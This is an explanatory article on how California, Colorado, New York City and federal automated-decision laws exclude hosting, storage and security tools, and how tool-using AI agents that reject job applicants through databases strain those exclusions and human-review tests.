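# AI agents and the legal exclusions for hosting, storage and security tools

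## What do these laws regulate, and what is a tool-using agent?

Automated-decision laws govern software that helps make decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. They give those people some rights, such as notice that software is involved and a chance to have a person review the result. They also usually contain an infrastructure exclusion, a clause listing ordinary technologies that do not count as decision software, such as web hosting, data storage, databases, spreadsheets, spam filters and firewalls.

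AI agents make these exclusions harder to apply. A tool-using agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by choosing actions, carrying them out through other software and reading the results. That software is often on the excluded list. An agent can turn down a job applicant by changing one value in a database, or shut a customer out by disabling an account.

California and Colorado both have rules with such a list, and both states' duties on businesses start on 1 January 2027. California's rules are in the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), and Colorado's are in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The governor signed the Colorado act on 14 May 2026, and it replaces the consumer protections for AI systems that the state passed in 2024, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making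 Technology* (2026). The EU's AI Act starts instead with a definition of an "AI system" as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents fit this definition.

### Which software falls under the state laws

Both states call the software they regulate automated decision-making technology, or ADMT. The laws impose duties only if the software processes personal data, its output factors into a decision about a person, and that decision concerns a subject the law lists.

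The condition about personal data is easy to meet. A program that reads CVs processes personal data, though one that predicts when a conveyor belt will fail normally does not. It is harder to determine whether the output plays a large enough part in a decision, and the states set different thresholds. California covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado imposes duties when the output materially influences a decision.

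The California and Colorado lists both include employment, housing, education, health care and financial or lending services. Colorado adds insurance, essential government services and public benefits. In California, CPPA's employment category includes hiring, firing, pay, independent contracting and the allocation of work to employees. Both states leave out advertising, so these rules don't cover a program that picks which coupon to send a shopper, however automated it is. California calls a decision on a listed subject a "significant decision", and Colorado calls it a "consequential decision".

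Neither state's core definition depends on whether the software is AI. During California's rule-making, a commenter asked the agency to put AI back into the definition, and the agency refused. CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, its published response to comments, explains that the definition already covers any technology that does the job described, including technology that uses AI. A script with a few fixed rules can therefore qualify, and an advanced model can fall outside the definition if nobody uses it for a listed decision.

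### What a rejected applicant gets

Suppose a company's software rejects someone who applied for a warehouse job, and the software meets all the conditions.

In California the company must give her a notice when or before it collects the data it plans to process. The notice must state the specific purpose, and CPPA rules out "to make a significant decision" as too generic. It must also explain what kind of output the software produces, how the company uses that output, and what would happen instead if she opted out. If she opts out after processing has begun, the company must stop within 15 business days. She can also ask afterwards how the software handled her data and what role its output played in the result.

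The opt-out has broad exceptions. A company need not offer one if it lets her appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. For hiring, it also need not offer one if it uses the software solely to assess her ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Companies could plausibly claim that exception for many hiring tools, so the rights to notice and an explanation are more secure than the right to opt out.

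Colorado gives her no opt-out. The employer must tell her beforehand that it uses covered software, though a prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also tell her how to get more information, including the software's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. She can then ask the employer to correct factual errors in her data. She can also ask for human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado General Assembly requires a trained reviewer who can override the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence and does not default to the software's output.

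Under these rules, the company owes her notice, a 30-day letter and a reviewer only if the software that rejected her meets the definition of ADMT. Other law still applies, and the Colorado act expressly leaves the state's anti-discrimination law in force. But an applicant who never learns that software rejected her has little to start a discrimination claim with. She also can't enforce the notice requirement herself. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and until 2030 must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation first. In California, she can file a sworn complaint with the agency if she knows there is something to complain about.

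### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when someone places it in a loop with tools, which are other software it can call. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast AI that gives one output per request with agents, which plan and adapt over a long sequence of actions with limited or intermittent human oversight.

The loop starts with a goal, which a person usually writes in ordinary language. The program around the model sends it the goal, a description of each available tool, and the form each tool's inputs must take. The model answers with text or with a tool call, a structured request such as "write this value to this record". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its programmers' guide *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". The customer's own application runs most tools, and Anthropic's servers run a few,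 such as web search. The result goes back to the model, which uses it to produce its next response. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call or when it reaches a limit.

Nobody has to spell out an agent's steps in advance. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the only instruction is to fix the failing tests in a piece of code. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Longer tasks can take dozens of tool calls. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, treats the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. It also lists the power to change things outside the model, by sending emails, moving money or modifying databases.

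### Permissions and connectors

The company that runs an agent can limit what it does. With the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, a programmer can approve some tools in advance and block others completely. In the default mode, each call to any other tool needs approval, and the call fails if the programmer has provided no way to request it. A looser mode approves file edits automatically. When the software refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The kit does not limit the number of rounds unless the programmer sets a limit.

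The agent needs a connector to reach a mailbox, a customer database or an identity system. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connectors. A connector that follows it publishes a list of tools, and can restrict the list to those the caller's credentials allow. The standard describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself. It requires access controls on the service's side. It also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but a connector can conform to the standard without this option.

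These controls mostly concern access. An agent with permission to update applicant records can either correct a phone number or reject the applicant, unless the company adds a check on the content of each call. Anthropic's kit allows such checks, but the company has to recognize the need for them and write them.

### One rejection in three tool calls

Recruitment is an ordinary use for agents. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection emails, using an applicant-tracking system, a calendar, email and an internal database. Suppose the warehouse employer tells an agent to review the new applications and reject anyone who does not meet the requirements. For one applicant, the trace, or record of the agent's actions, might look like this.

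| Tool call from the model | Software that runs it | What that software does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file for application 212 | File storage | Returns the text of the CV |
| Set the status of application 212 to "rejected" | Database | Writes one value to one row and confirms it |
| Send the applicant the standard rejection message | Mail system | Delivers the message |

The storage, database and mail system do exactly what they would do for a recruiter at a keyboard. But the model, rather than a person, now compares the CV with the requirements and decides. This step comes between reading the file and writing the status, and the table does not list it.

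It may leave no separate output either. Colorado's definition of ADMT mentions predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings and scores, along with "other information" used in a decision. A recruiter can look at a score before acting. In the trace, the only visible output is the tool call containing the word "rejected", so the choice and its execution appear together. Anthropic encourages this design. If programmers are writing code to extract a decision from the model's text, Anthropic advises, "that decision should have been a tool call". This is sensible engineering because a structured request is more reliable than a sentence that a program has to interpret, but it also means that a hiring decision can look like routine database traffic in the company's logs.

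There are two accurate descriptions of what happened to the applicant. The first starts with the software that changed her record, which is a database, and databases are on the excluded list in both states. The second starts with the model that processed her personal data, picked the value, and determined whether she remained under consideration. For an agent that the employer bought separately, the second fits better, because the database's exclusion covers only the database and neither state's list names language models or agents. Colorado's list mentions language models only to deny the exclusion to spreadsheets that use them.

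Permissions can change who decides, even when the model, the CV and the database stay the same. If the agent can only read, it reports its assessment and the recruiter changes the record. If each write needs approval, the recruiter sees a prompt and clicks. If the employer has approved writes in advance, the applicant may get her rejection before anyone at the company has opened her file. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents break an assumption behind much regulation, that a human user always stands between an AI system and its effects. The trace supports this only partly, because whether a person stands between the agent and its effects depends on a setting, and on how carefully that person reads before clicking.

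### Agents outside the tool and agents inside it

In the trace, the agent and the database are separate products. The same is true today with the Claude Agent SDK, which a company uses to build the agent loop into its own application and connect it to databases, browsers and other services that may come from different suppliers. Anyone applying an exclusion can therefore use the boundary between products to distinguish the software that chooses actions from the software that stores data.

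Other makers put the agent inside the tool. Oracle's *Select AI Agent* describes a framework for agents that run inside its Autonomous AI Database, where they reason about requests, call tools and reflect on the results. A February 2026 release note, Oracle's *Select AI Agent (autonomous agent framework)*, says these tools can include database queries, web search and notifications. Customers can also add their own procedures. If a customer added one that updates applicant records, a product that Oracle sells as a database could plausibly run the whole warehouse trace, from reading the application and choosing the value to storing it and notifying the applicant.

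Spreadsheet software has changed in the same way. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* explains that Copilot changes the workbook directly in editing mode but keeps its answers in the chat in chat mode. Microsoft previously marketed the editing feature as "Agent Mode". If a recruiter asks Copilot to mark the applicants who fall short, it could fill in a column in editing mode or offer a suggestion in chat mode. The finished file may not show whether a person or a model filled in the column.

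Oracle's built-in agent works in nearly the same way as a separate agent. Oracle's *Select AI Agent Concepts* defines an action as an instruction that triggers a tool. The platform runs the tool and returns an observation for the next step. Anthropic describes the same loop under another name. The difference is how much a single product name covers, which matters because the exclusion lists consist largely of everyday names such as "databases" and "spreadsheets". If "database" means everything sold under that name, a supplier could bring a model within the exclusion by building it into a database. If the word means only storing and retrieving data, Oracle's built-in agent would be treated the same as one that reaches the database through a connector.

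## Why were hosting, storage and security tools excluded?

Drafters added these exclusions mainly to narrow definitions that would otherwise be too broad. A law covering any software whose output helps someone make a decision would cover a recruiter's calculator as well as a hiring algorithm. Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, accepts that a broad definition needs exemptions, because most of the modern software that governments use relies on algorithms and statistics. She adds that exemptions make enforcement clearer and help answer complaints that a law is vague or overbroad.

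### The pocket calculator problem

A 2018 New York City law set up a task force on the automated systems that city agencies use. The law covered "computerized implementations of algorithms" that make decisions or help people make them. At a public hearing in 2019, the task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, said the definition was so broad that "it could even include a pocket calculator" (Brooklyn Eagle, 2019).

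Some of his colleagues did not think this was a defect. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes a member from outside government who recalled that the non-governmental members had repeatedly argued for a broad definition. They thought whether a system counted should depend on what it was used for, so a spreadsheet could qualify. The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) acknowledges that the members did not agree on every relevant issue.

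The first Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in Congress, drew a similar complaint that year. It would have made large companies assess the impact of their "high-risk" automated decision systems, and it had no infrastructure exclusion. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, New (2019) called the bill's high-risk definitions overly broad. His example was a clothing retailer that uses the gender breakdown of its customers to allocate floor space, which the bill would have treated as high-risk because of the kind of data involved. But New did not propose excluding hosting or firewalls. He wanted the bill to cover all high-risk decisions, including those that people make without software.

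The sponsors rewrote the bill for 2022. Senator Baldwin (2022), a co-sponsor, announced that the sponsors had consulted dozens of experts, advocacy groups and other stakeholders, and that the new version clarified which algorithms and companies it covered. This version introduced the term "passive computing infrastructure".

Hosting companies and similar businesses had a plausible interest in that clarity, although Richardson makes the argument for the sake of regulators, not companies. Under the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, which kept the term, a covered company must assess each system's impact, consult the people affected where possible, report every year to the Federal Trade Commission and keep records for three years after it stops using the system. Some duties also apply to suppliers with as little as $5 million in annual receipts if they expect larger companies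 to use their systems for important decisions. A web host cannot inspect every customer's hiring process, and a named exclusion lets its lawyers conclude that the law does not apply without doing so.

### The texts from 2021 to 2024

The exclusion in New York City's Local Law 144 came shortly before the one in Congress. The law requires employers to commission a bias audit before they use certain hiring and promotion software. New York City (2021) defined that software as a computational process, derived from AI or statistical methods, that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The definition excludes any tool that does not automate, support or replace discretionary decisions and that "does not materially impact natural persons". The examples include spam filters, firewalls, antivirus programs, calculators, spreadsheets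 and databases.

New York's examples are mostly office software, while the federal bills mostly list services that carry or store data. The bills define passive computing infrastructure as "any intermediary technology that does not influence or determine the outcome of a decision", and give as examples web hosting, domain registration, networking, caching (keeping temporary copies of data so that pages load faster), data storage and cybersecurity. Congress passed none of the 2019, 2022 and 2023 bills, and members reintroduced the act as the U.S. House's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025).

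Richardson's article dates from the same year as the first federal text with the exclusion. Her narrower definition covers "any systems, software, or processes that use computation to aid or replace government decisions", and the bills similarly cover a system, software or process that uses computation. But neither of her two definitions mentions passive computing infrastructure. She wanted policymakers to write the definition first and then consider exemptions one system at a time, looking at how agencies use each system, its history and its effects.

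Richardson tried this on two ordinary products. She exempted spam filters. They meet the technical part of her definition because they classify messages, but agencies do not use them to inform decisions about people. A faulty filter could block an important email and affect someone's case, but she considers that link conjectural. She did not give accounting software a general exemption, because some packages also handle hiring, layoffs, scheduling and contracting, and their figures can inform cuts to public services. She concluded that policymakers must consider how software is used as well as what type it is.

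California's Assembly Bill 302 (2023) requires an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use. Its definition closely follows New York's, but its exclusion lists products without setting any test of what they do. The list covers spam email filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity and access management tools, calculators, databases and datasets.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (March 2024) merged the two families of examples and restored a test. Its list opens with web hosting, domain registration, networking and caching, in the same order as the federal bills, and ends with spellchecking, calculators, databases, spreadsheets "or similar technologies". The definition excludes these technologies provided that they "do not execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking,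 or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking".

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, has a similar list. It excludes firewalls, databases, data storage, cybersecurity, spreadsheets, web hosting and other technologies from its definition of a high-risk AI system, unless they "make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". The bill defines a substantial factor as one that an AI system generates, that assists in making the decision and that can alter its outcome. The 2026 act, which has its own list, replaced these provisions before they took effect.

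### Three drafting forms and one firewall

These texts word their exclusions in three ways. The federal bills and Local Law 144 exclude technologies that are passive and then give examples. Colorado's 2024 act and California's draft rules name the excluded technologies and add a condition. Assembly Bill 302 lists the excluded technologies without a condition.

Suppose an employer's job portal sits behind a firewall. At first the firewall only blocks connections that carry malware. Then the employer turns on a feature that uses a statistical model to score visitors based on their personal data, and sets it to refuse job applications from anyone with a low score, without human review.

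| Drafting form | Firewall that blocks malware | Same firewall, rejecting applicants by score |
|---|---|---|
| Definition by passivity, with examples | Excluded | Not excluded, because it determines the outcome |
| Conditional list | Excluded | Not excluded, because it makes the decision |
| Unconditional list | Excluded | Excluded, if the scoring feature counts as part of the "firewall" |

The unconditional row applies only if a law for private employers borrows the wording of Assembly Bill 302, because the bill itself concerns state agencies. Even then, the argument would depend entirely on the meaning of "firewall", and a regulator could reply that a firewall filters network traffic, which is different from scoring job applicants.

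The first two forms give the same results here, but the federal definition leaves more room for argument because it says "including" before its list of examples. A security vendor could read this to mean that Congress has declared all cybersecurity products passive. The better reading is that the examples illustrate the definition, so a product counts as passive only while it does not influence a decision. A conditional list mostly avoids this dispute because it expressly applies the condition to every item.

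The texts also differ in how they treat accidents. If the firewall mistakes an applicant's home network for an attacker and blocks her, causing her to miss the deadline, it has arguably influenced the outcome. The federal definition has no word such as "materially" to rule out small or accidental influence. The firewall may also lose its exclusion under Local Law 144, because it has arguably had a material impact on a person. But a tool that loses an exclusion has no duties under the law unless it also meets the main definition. This firewall produced no score that anyone used in a hiring decision, so it would not need a bias audit.

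The passive and conditional exclusions remove almost nothing. Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one, and it excluded the listed technologies unless they did one of those things. California's draft exclusions repeat its own definition in the same way. Local Law 144 never covered tools that do not "substantially assist or replace" discretion. Without any of these exclusions, the laws would have covered the same software, but the lists reassure people who make tools such as spreadsheets and firewalls.

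A list that changes nothing is harmless only if everyone reads it that way. Courts usually try to give every clause of a statute some effect, so a company could argue that such a list must have been meant to do more, and that a listed product should get at least the benefit of the doubt. That argument should fail under Colorado's and California's texts because their conditions are explicit, but it has a better chance under the federal wording. Only the unconditional list clearly excludes software that the main definition would otherwise cover.

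### Renaming a product to escape

Richardson warned that blanket exemptions give developers a "perverse incentive" to design or rebuild products to escape scrutiny. She also warned against granting exemptions based on marketing material or an agency's own assurances. Her sources for the incentive cover the AI race and the industry's influence over AI rules. They don't document a company that redesigned a product to fit an exemption, so her claim about the incentive is a prediction, though a reasonable one.

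She has better evidence that ordinary software can do serious harm without being renamed. In Idaho, a formula in an Excel spreadsheet cut Medicaid benefits by 20 or 30 percent for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The cuts worsened some plaintiffs' health, and a court eventually found them unconstitutional. A bare list that included "spreadsheet" would have exempted the formula, but a conditional list would not, because the formula determined how much each person received.

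Police gang databases are a harder case. Richardson counts them as automated decision systems, although officers choose whom to enter and which label to apply. Other officials then rely on the label, and it can affect a person's schooling, job, housing or immigration case. This complicates the idea that data storage is passive, because a stored record can influence a decision even when the software has computed nothing. Someone defending the federal wording could answer that the officer's label influences the decision and the database only delivers it. That is fair for a single record, but less convincing for a system whose whole purpose is to show that label to other officials.

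The California Privacy Protection Agency's 2024 drafts prohibited businesses from using the listed technologies "to circumvent" the requirements. Under the March draft, for example, a company that used spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to fire was using automated decision-making technology.

By November, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) had replaced that example with two others. In the first, a business runs a regression in a spreadsheet to find what its best managers have in common, then looks for those traits in junior employees to decide whom to promote. This counts because the spreadsheet replaces human decision-making. In the second, a manager enters scores that colleagues and other managers gave to junior employees, the spreadsheet calculates each person's final score, and the manager uses the results to decide promotions.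 This does not count because the spreadsheet only organizes human evaluations.

These two examples are more useful than the earlier one because they show that the difference depends on where the judgment comes from. In the regression example the software finds the criterion, whereas in the second example people have already judged each employee and the software does the arithmetic. But the second example fits poorly with the draft's own definition, under which a score "substantially facilitates" a decision if a reviewer uses it as a primary factor. The agency seems to have wanted to exempt simple averaging, even when the average determines who gets promoted.

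A broad definition can also benefit industry. A 2025 budget bill in the House of Representatives would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own laws on AI and automated decision systems for ten years. Its definition used New York's language about scores, classifications and recommendations. Tech Policy Press' *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* argues that the definition covered "any meaningful use of a computer". Because the bill blocked state laws instead of imposing duties, this breadth would have shielded far more software from state law rather than burdening makers of products such as calculators. The Senate removed the provision.

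### Did anyone plan for software that acts?

Drafters before 2025 did consider software that makes decisions without a person. New York, Colorado and California all covered tools that make or replace human decisions, and Richardson's broader definition includes systems that "automate" them. But none of these exclusions addresses the case where other software operates an excluded tool. In California's examples, a business or a manager uses the spreadsheet.

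Colorado's 2024 list shows that its drafters pictured language models as chatbots. One item was technology that talks with consumers in natural language to give information, make referrals or recommendations and answer questions, provided that a use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. This does not describe a program that reads an application and changes the applicant's record.

California's drafts came closest to addressing AI agents. They defined artificial intelligence as varying in its "levels of autonomy", and they mentioned large language models, but as systems that create text, images, audio or video. The exclusion did not depend on autonomy. The definition of automated decision-making technology was more relevant, because it included using computation "to execute a decision". In the warehouse example, the database that records "rejected" in the applicant's row and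 the mail system that sends her the result both arguably execute a decision.

Read literally, though, those words would apply too broadly. The database executes the decision in the same way when a recruiter has read the file and typed the rejection herself, so it would lose its exclusion whenever anyone used it to record a rejection. The final rule dropped the word "execute".

The passive form works rather well for agents, apparently by luck. A database is still an "intermediary technology" when it carries out an agent's request, and the agent has determined the outcome by choosing the value. A conditional list gives the same result when the agent and the database are separate products. When a supplier builds the agent into the database, as Oracle does, the passive form and the conditional list still depend on what the combined product does, but an unconditional list depends on how much the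 word "database" covers.

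## How does California treat an excluded tool that replaces a human decision?

California's final privacy rule excludes listed tools such as spreadsheets and databases only if they don't replace human decision-making. An employer therefore can't avoid the rule by having one of these tools reject applicants. It can be hard to tell whether a tool has replaced a human decision, especially when an agent proposes the outcome and someone at the company approves it.

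### The definition and the list

The definition is in section 7001(e) of the regulations. CPPA defines ADMT as technology that handles personal data and uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. That term has a specific meaning. The human reviewer must:

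- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyze the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

California's exclusion applies only to tools that "do not replace human decisionmaking". Subject to that condition, it covers services that carry or store data (web hosting, domain registration, networking, caching, website loading and data storage), security tools (firewalls, antivirus and anti-malware software, and filters for spam and robocalls), and spellcheckers, calculators, databases and spreadsheets.

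The 2024 draft also excluded "similar technologies", but the final list is closed. In the warehouse example, the list includes the file storage and the database but not the mail system. This makes little difference, because an unlisted product is covered only if it meets the main definition, and a mail system that delivers a recruiter's message does not meet it.

The regulations also exclude one use of software. If software turns down a tenant solely because the apartment is taken or her payment did not arrive, the refusal does not count as a significant decision. This exclusion is easier to apply to an agent because it depends on the reason for the refusal rather than what the supplier calls the product.

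The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed the regulations on 22 November 2024, issued a narrower version on 9 May 2025 and adopted it on 24 July, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) is dated 22 September, and the regulations took effect on 1 January 2026.

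Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on notice, opt-out and access. A business that uses ADMT for significant decisions must also assess the risks to people's privacy. This duty began on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Businesses must attest by 1 April 2028 that they have completed the assessments.

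### "Replace" and "substantially replace"

California's main definition of automated decision-making technology covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, but the condition on the exclusion uses only the word "replace". The law firm Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations* points out that the regulations define "substantially replace" but not "replace".

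A company could try to use this gap. Suppose a recruiter scores applicants with a spreadsheet formula and rejects the lowest scorers without reading their applications. The company could argue that the spreadsheet keeps its exclusion because a person still made each decision, so the spreadsheet only "substantially" replaced her judgment. Yet specialist screening software used the same way would clearly be ADMT.

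The California Privacy Protection Agency's explanation supports a broader reading of the condition. The agency wrote that businesses cannot avoid the rules by "configuring and using the listed technologies to make significant decisions without human involvement". The regulations define substantially replacing a human decision as acting on output without human involvement, so the agency evidently meant the condition to cover substantial as well as full replacement. This is the better reading, since the narrow one would allow the circumvention that the condition is supposed to prevent. But the agency could have made this clear by repeating the word "substantially" in the condition.

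According to the same document, the agency dropped "execute a decision" from the 2024 draft because it considered the phrase a duplicate of "replace human decisionmaking". This suggests the agency never wanted to cover a database merely because it records a recruiter's decision.

If an employer buys an agent and a database separately, the database can keep its exclusion, but that doesn't help the employer because the agent is ADMT by itself. If a supplier builds the agent into the database, as Oracle does, the combined product loses the exclusion.

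### Calculators, search terms and agents

Some commenters wanted CPPA to remove the condition. They argued that it defeated the purpose of the exclusion, and that a decision based solely on a calculator, "while perhaps not advisable", should not be within scope. CPPA kept the condition to stop businesses from circumventing the requirements when a listed tool replaces a human decision. It did not discuss the calculator example in its reply.

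Read literally, the definition may cover a landlord who uses a calculator to divide each applicant's rent by her income and rejects everyone above a fixed ratio without looking at anything else. He would struggle to show that he analyzed the output together with other relevant information. A calculator still seems an unlikely replacement for a person, because it can't choose its inputs or act on the answer.

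The 2024 draft included an example of a manager who totals colleagues' evaluation scores. The example offered some protection against such results, but the California Privacy Protection Agency deleted it as unnecessary. A manager who promotes people by their totals can still argue that humans made the underlying judgments, but she can no longer cite an example in the regulation.

Commenters also asked for an exclusion for "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. CPPA refused, partly because it was unclear what the term would include. CPPA added that the requirements would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. This matters for agents that screen candidates, because a search that removes 150 of 200 applicants can decide the outcome for those 150 even if a recruiter carefully reads the other 50 applications.

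Comment 389 objected that the definition could cover "emerging agentic AI systems that automate routine business functions", and argued that these tools should not carry the same burdens as systems for lending, hiring or housing. The agency disagreed, saying that a business that uses these tools as ADMT to make a significant decision must assess the risks, give notice, and provide the opt-out and access rights. It also said that the definition would not cover low-risk uses.

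California has no separate test for AI agents. The duties apply to an agent that rejects job applicants by itself, but normally not to one that pays invoices, because it makes no significant decision about a person.

However, routine work and significant decisions overlap more than this exchange suggests. The CPPA counts allocating work to employees as a significant decision. An agent that assigns customer complaints to staff based on their past performance is automating a routine business function, but each assignment may also be a significant decision. If nobody reviews the assignments, the employer owes its staff a notice and, on request, an explanation.

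Several provisions reduce the employer's burden. The employer does not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the software only to allocate work or pay, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. One notice can cover systematic use. If the employer has used the software on the same person more than four times in 12 months, it can summarize the outputs instead of explaining each one.

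### A ranked list and a person who approves it

The most important change between the draft and the final rule concerns agents that make recommendations. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text* (2024) defined ADMT to include technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that a person uses its output as a key factor. The final text omits this category. The agency explained that it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use and simplify implementation for businesses, and that commenters had asked for a definition closer to those in other jurisdictions.

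Data Privacy and Security Insider's *New Updates to CCPA Regulations* (2025) says the new definition does not cover technology that helps a human make a decision. This is correct only if the human meets all three requirements.

Suppose the warehouse employer has 200 applications and 20 interview places. An agent ranks the applicants and proposes rejecting the bottom 180, and a recruiter must approve the list. Whether the agent is ADMT depends on what she does with the list.

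If a reviewer glances at the agent's list of rejections and clicks "approve", the tool has replaced a human decision. She has the authority to change the outcome, but she has not analyzed anything. Approving each rejection separately does not change this result if she sees only a prompt to set application 212 to "rejected", because the prompt shows her the agent's output and none of the other information relevant to the decision.

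Suppose she reads the top 20 applications closely and never opens the other 180. Her work on the 20 should not count as human involvement for the rest. The opt-out right in the regulations concerns a significant decision about "the consumer", so it makes sense to apply the test to each applicant separately. The other 180 applicants were assessed only by the agent's ranking. The agency's answer about search terms supports this reading.

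The recruiter might instead check a sample of the rejections. Commenters had asked for a test of whether the reviewer is equipped to analyze outputs "when appropriate", without mandatory review of every result. CPPA rejected the comment without responding to that point in particular, but it did say that a reviewer need not examine "all" information. The recruiter therefore probably has to give every applicant some individual review, but can skip irrelevant documents.

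Finally, she might go through every application alongside the ranking, understand how the agent produced the ranking, and move several people up or down. The agent is then not ADMT, and the applicants have no right under these rules to a notice, an opt-out or an explanation. This is true even if the ranking was the main reason most of them were turned down. Under the 2024 draft, the agent would have been ADMT if she used the ranking as a key factor.

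An employer therefore owes applicants no notice if the recruiter reviews every application, but it must give them one if it uses the tool to save most of her time. The hiring exception makes the second option less burdensome, because an employer that meets its terms does not have to offer an opt-out.

The requirement that the reviewer know how to interpret the output is the hardest to apply to an agent. A recruiter can learn how a scoring formula weighs experience against qualifications, but a language model may have ranked the CVs from two sentences of instructions, with no fixed weights to explain. Some commenters wanted developers to give reviewers a thorough description of the technology's decision logic, but the agency did not add this to the rule.

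California applies a wider test to its own agencies, which must report their high-risk systems for the inventory created by Assembly Bill 302. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a generative AI system that scores job applications and a state employee who relies on the scores to advance or reject applicants. The department considers this system high-risk because it assists a human decision. A private employer using the same software would fall outside the privacy rule if its recruiter did the required analysis.

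### Can token review defeat the rule?

Critics told the agency that the new definition would exempt systems where a human has "even glancing involvement". They said that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to avoid New York City's Local Law 144. They also cited research showing that people tend to rely too much on automated systems (automation bias). Other commenters said that human oversight had not prevented biased results, and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources.

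CPPA replied that a business cannot "self-certify" its way out of coverage and that the definition sets a performance-based standard. It did not add the words about time and resources because it thought a reviewer who must analyze the output already has to devote the time and resources needed to do so.

The regulations support the agency's view that glancing human involvement does not take software outside the rules. They list the role of a person who takes part "in a manner that does not meet the requirements" for human involvement as an example of what the advance notice and the later explanation may include. That example would be pointless if any human participation took the software outside the rules. The regulation's three requirements should prevail over the loose summary in the Final Statement of Reasons, which a company might quote because it describes the target as use "without any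 human involvement".

The critics are more persuasive about enforcement. The company first judges for itself whether its recruiters do enough. If it decides they do, it sends no notice, and applicants have little reason to suspect a violation. The definition doesn't set a minimum time for a review or require a record of it. CPPA can open an investigation on its own initiative, and an agent's logs could then be useful. If a log showed one recruiter approving 180 rejections in two minutes, it would be hard to argue that the recruiter had analyzed them.

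The agency also does not adequately address how the software can influence even a conscientious reviewer. A recruiter who knows that an applicant ranked 190th out of 200 may read the CV looking for reasons to agree with the ranking, but the rule still treats the result as a human decision. The agency did not deny that this happens. It said that existing law already prohibits unlawful discrimination and that the regulations address the higher-risk use. This explains its choice but does not show that careful review eliminates automation bias.

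Nobody yet knows how strictly the California Privacy Protection Agency will apply the test, because the notice and opt-out duties did not apply in 2026. The agency's *Laws and regulations* lists no proposed regulations that would change the definition of ADMT. But the agency collected preliminary comments on employee data until 20 May 2026, and it has said it may revisit the definition to strengthen privacy protections.

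### The Civil Rights Council's employment rules

California employers must also follow a second set of rules, which use a wider test. The Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under the state's civil rights laws, approved them on 21 March 2025, as the law firm Ogletree (2025) reported. They took effect on 1 October 2025. The Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) explains that using an automated-decision system may violate state law if it harms applicants or employees based on characteristics such as gender, race or disability.

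California's employment discrimination regulations define an automated-decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). The California Civil Rights Council's *Automated Decision Regulations Initial Statement* (2024) used almost the same words. An agent that ranks applicants facilitates a decision even if the recruiter reviews the ranking carefully, so these rules cover the recommending agents that the privacy agency left out.

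The council has its own infrastructure exclusion. Its list, according to DCI Consulting's *2025 California FEHA Amendments Summary* (2026), closely resembles the privacy agency's but adds word processing, map navigation and "similar technologies". These tools are excluded only if they do not make a decision about an employment benefit.

The California Privacy Protection Agency says it worded its condition to harmonize with the council's, but the two similarly worded conditions have different effects. In the privacy rule, the condition roughly matches the main definition, so the exclusion removes almost nothing from that definition. The council's main definition covers systems that make or facilitate decisions, but a listed tool loses the exclusion only if it makes one. A spreadsheet that facilitates a hiring decision but leaves the choice to the manager therefore appears to be excluded.

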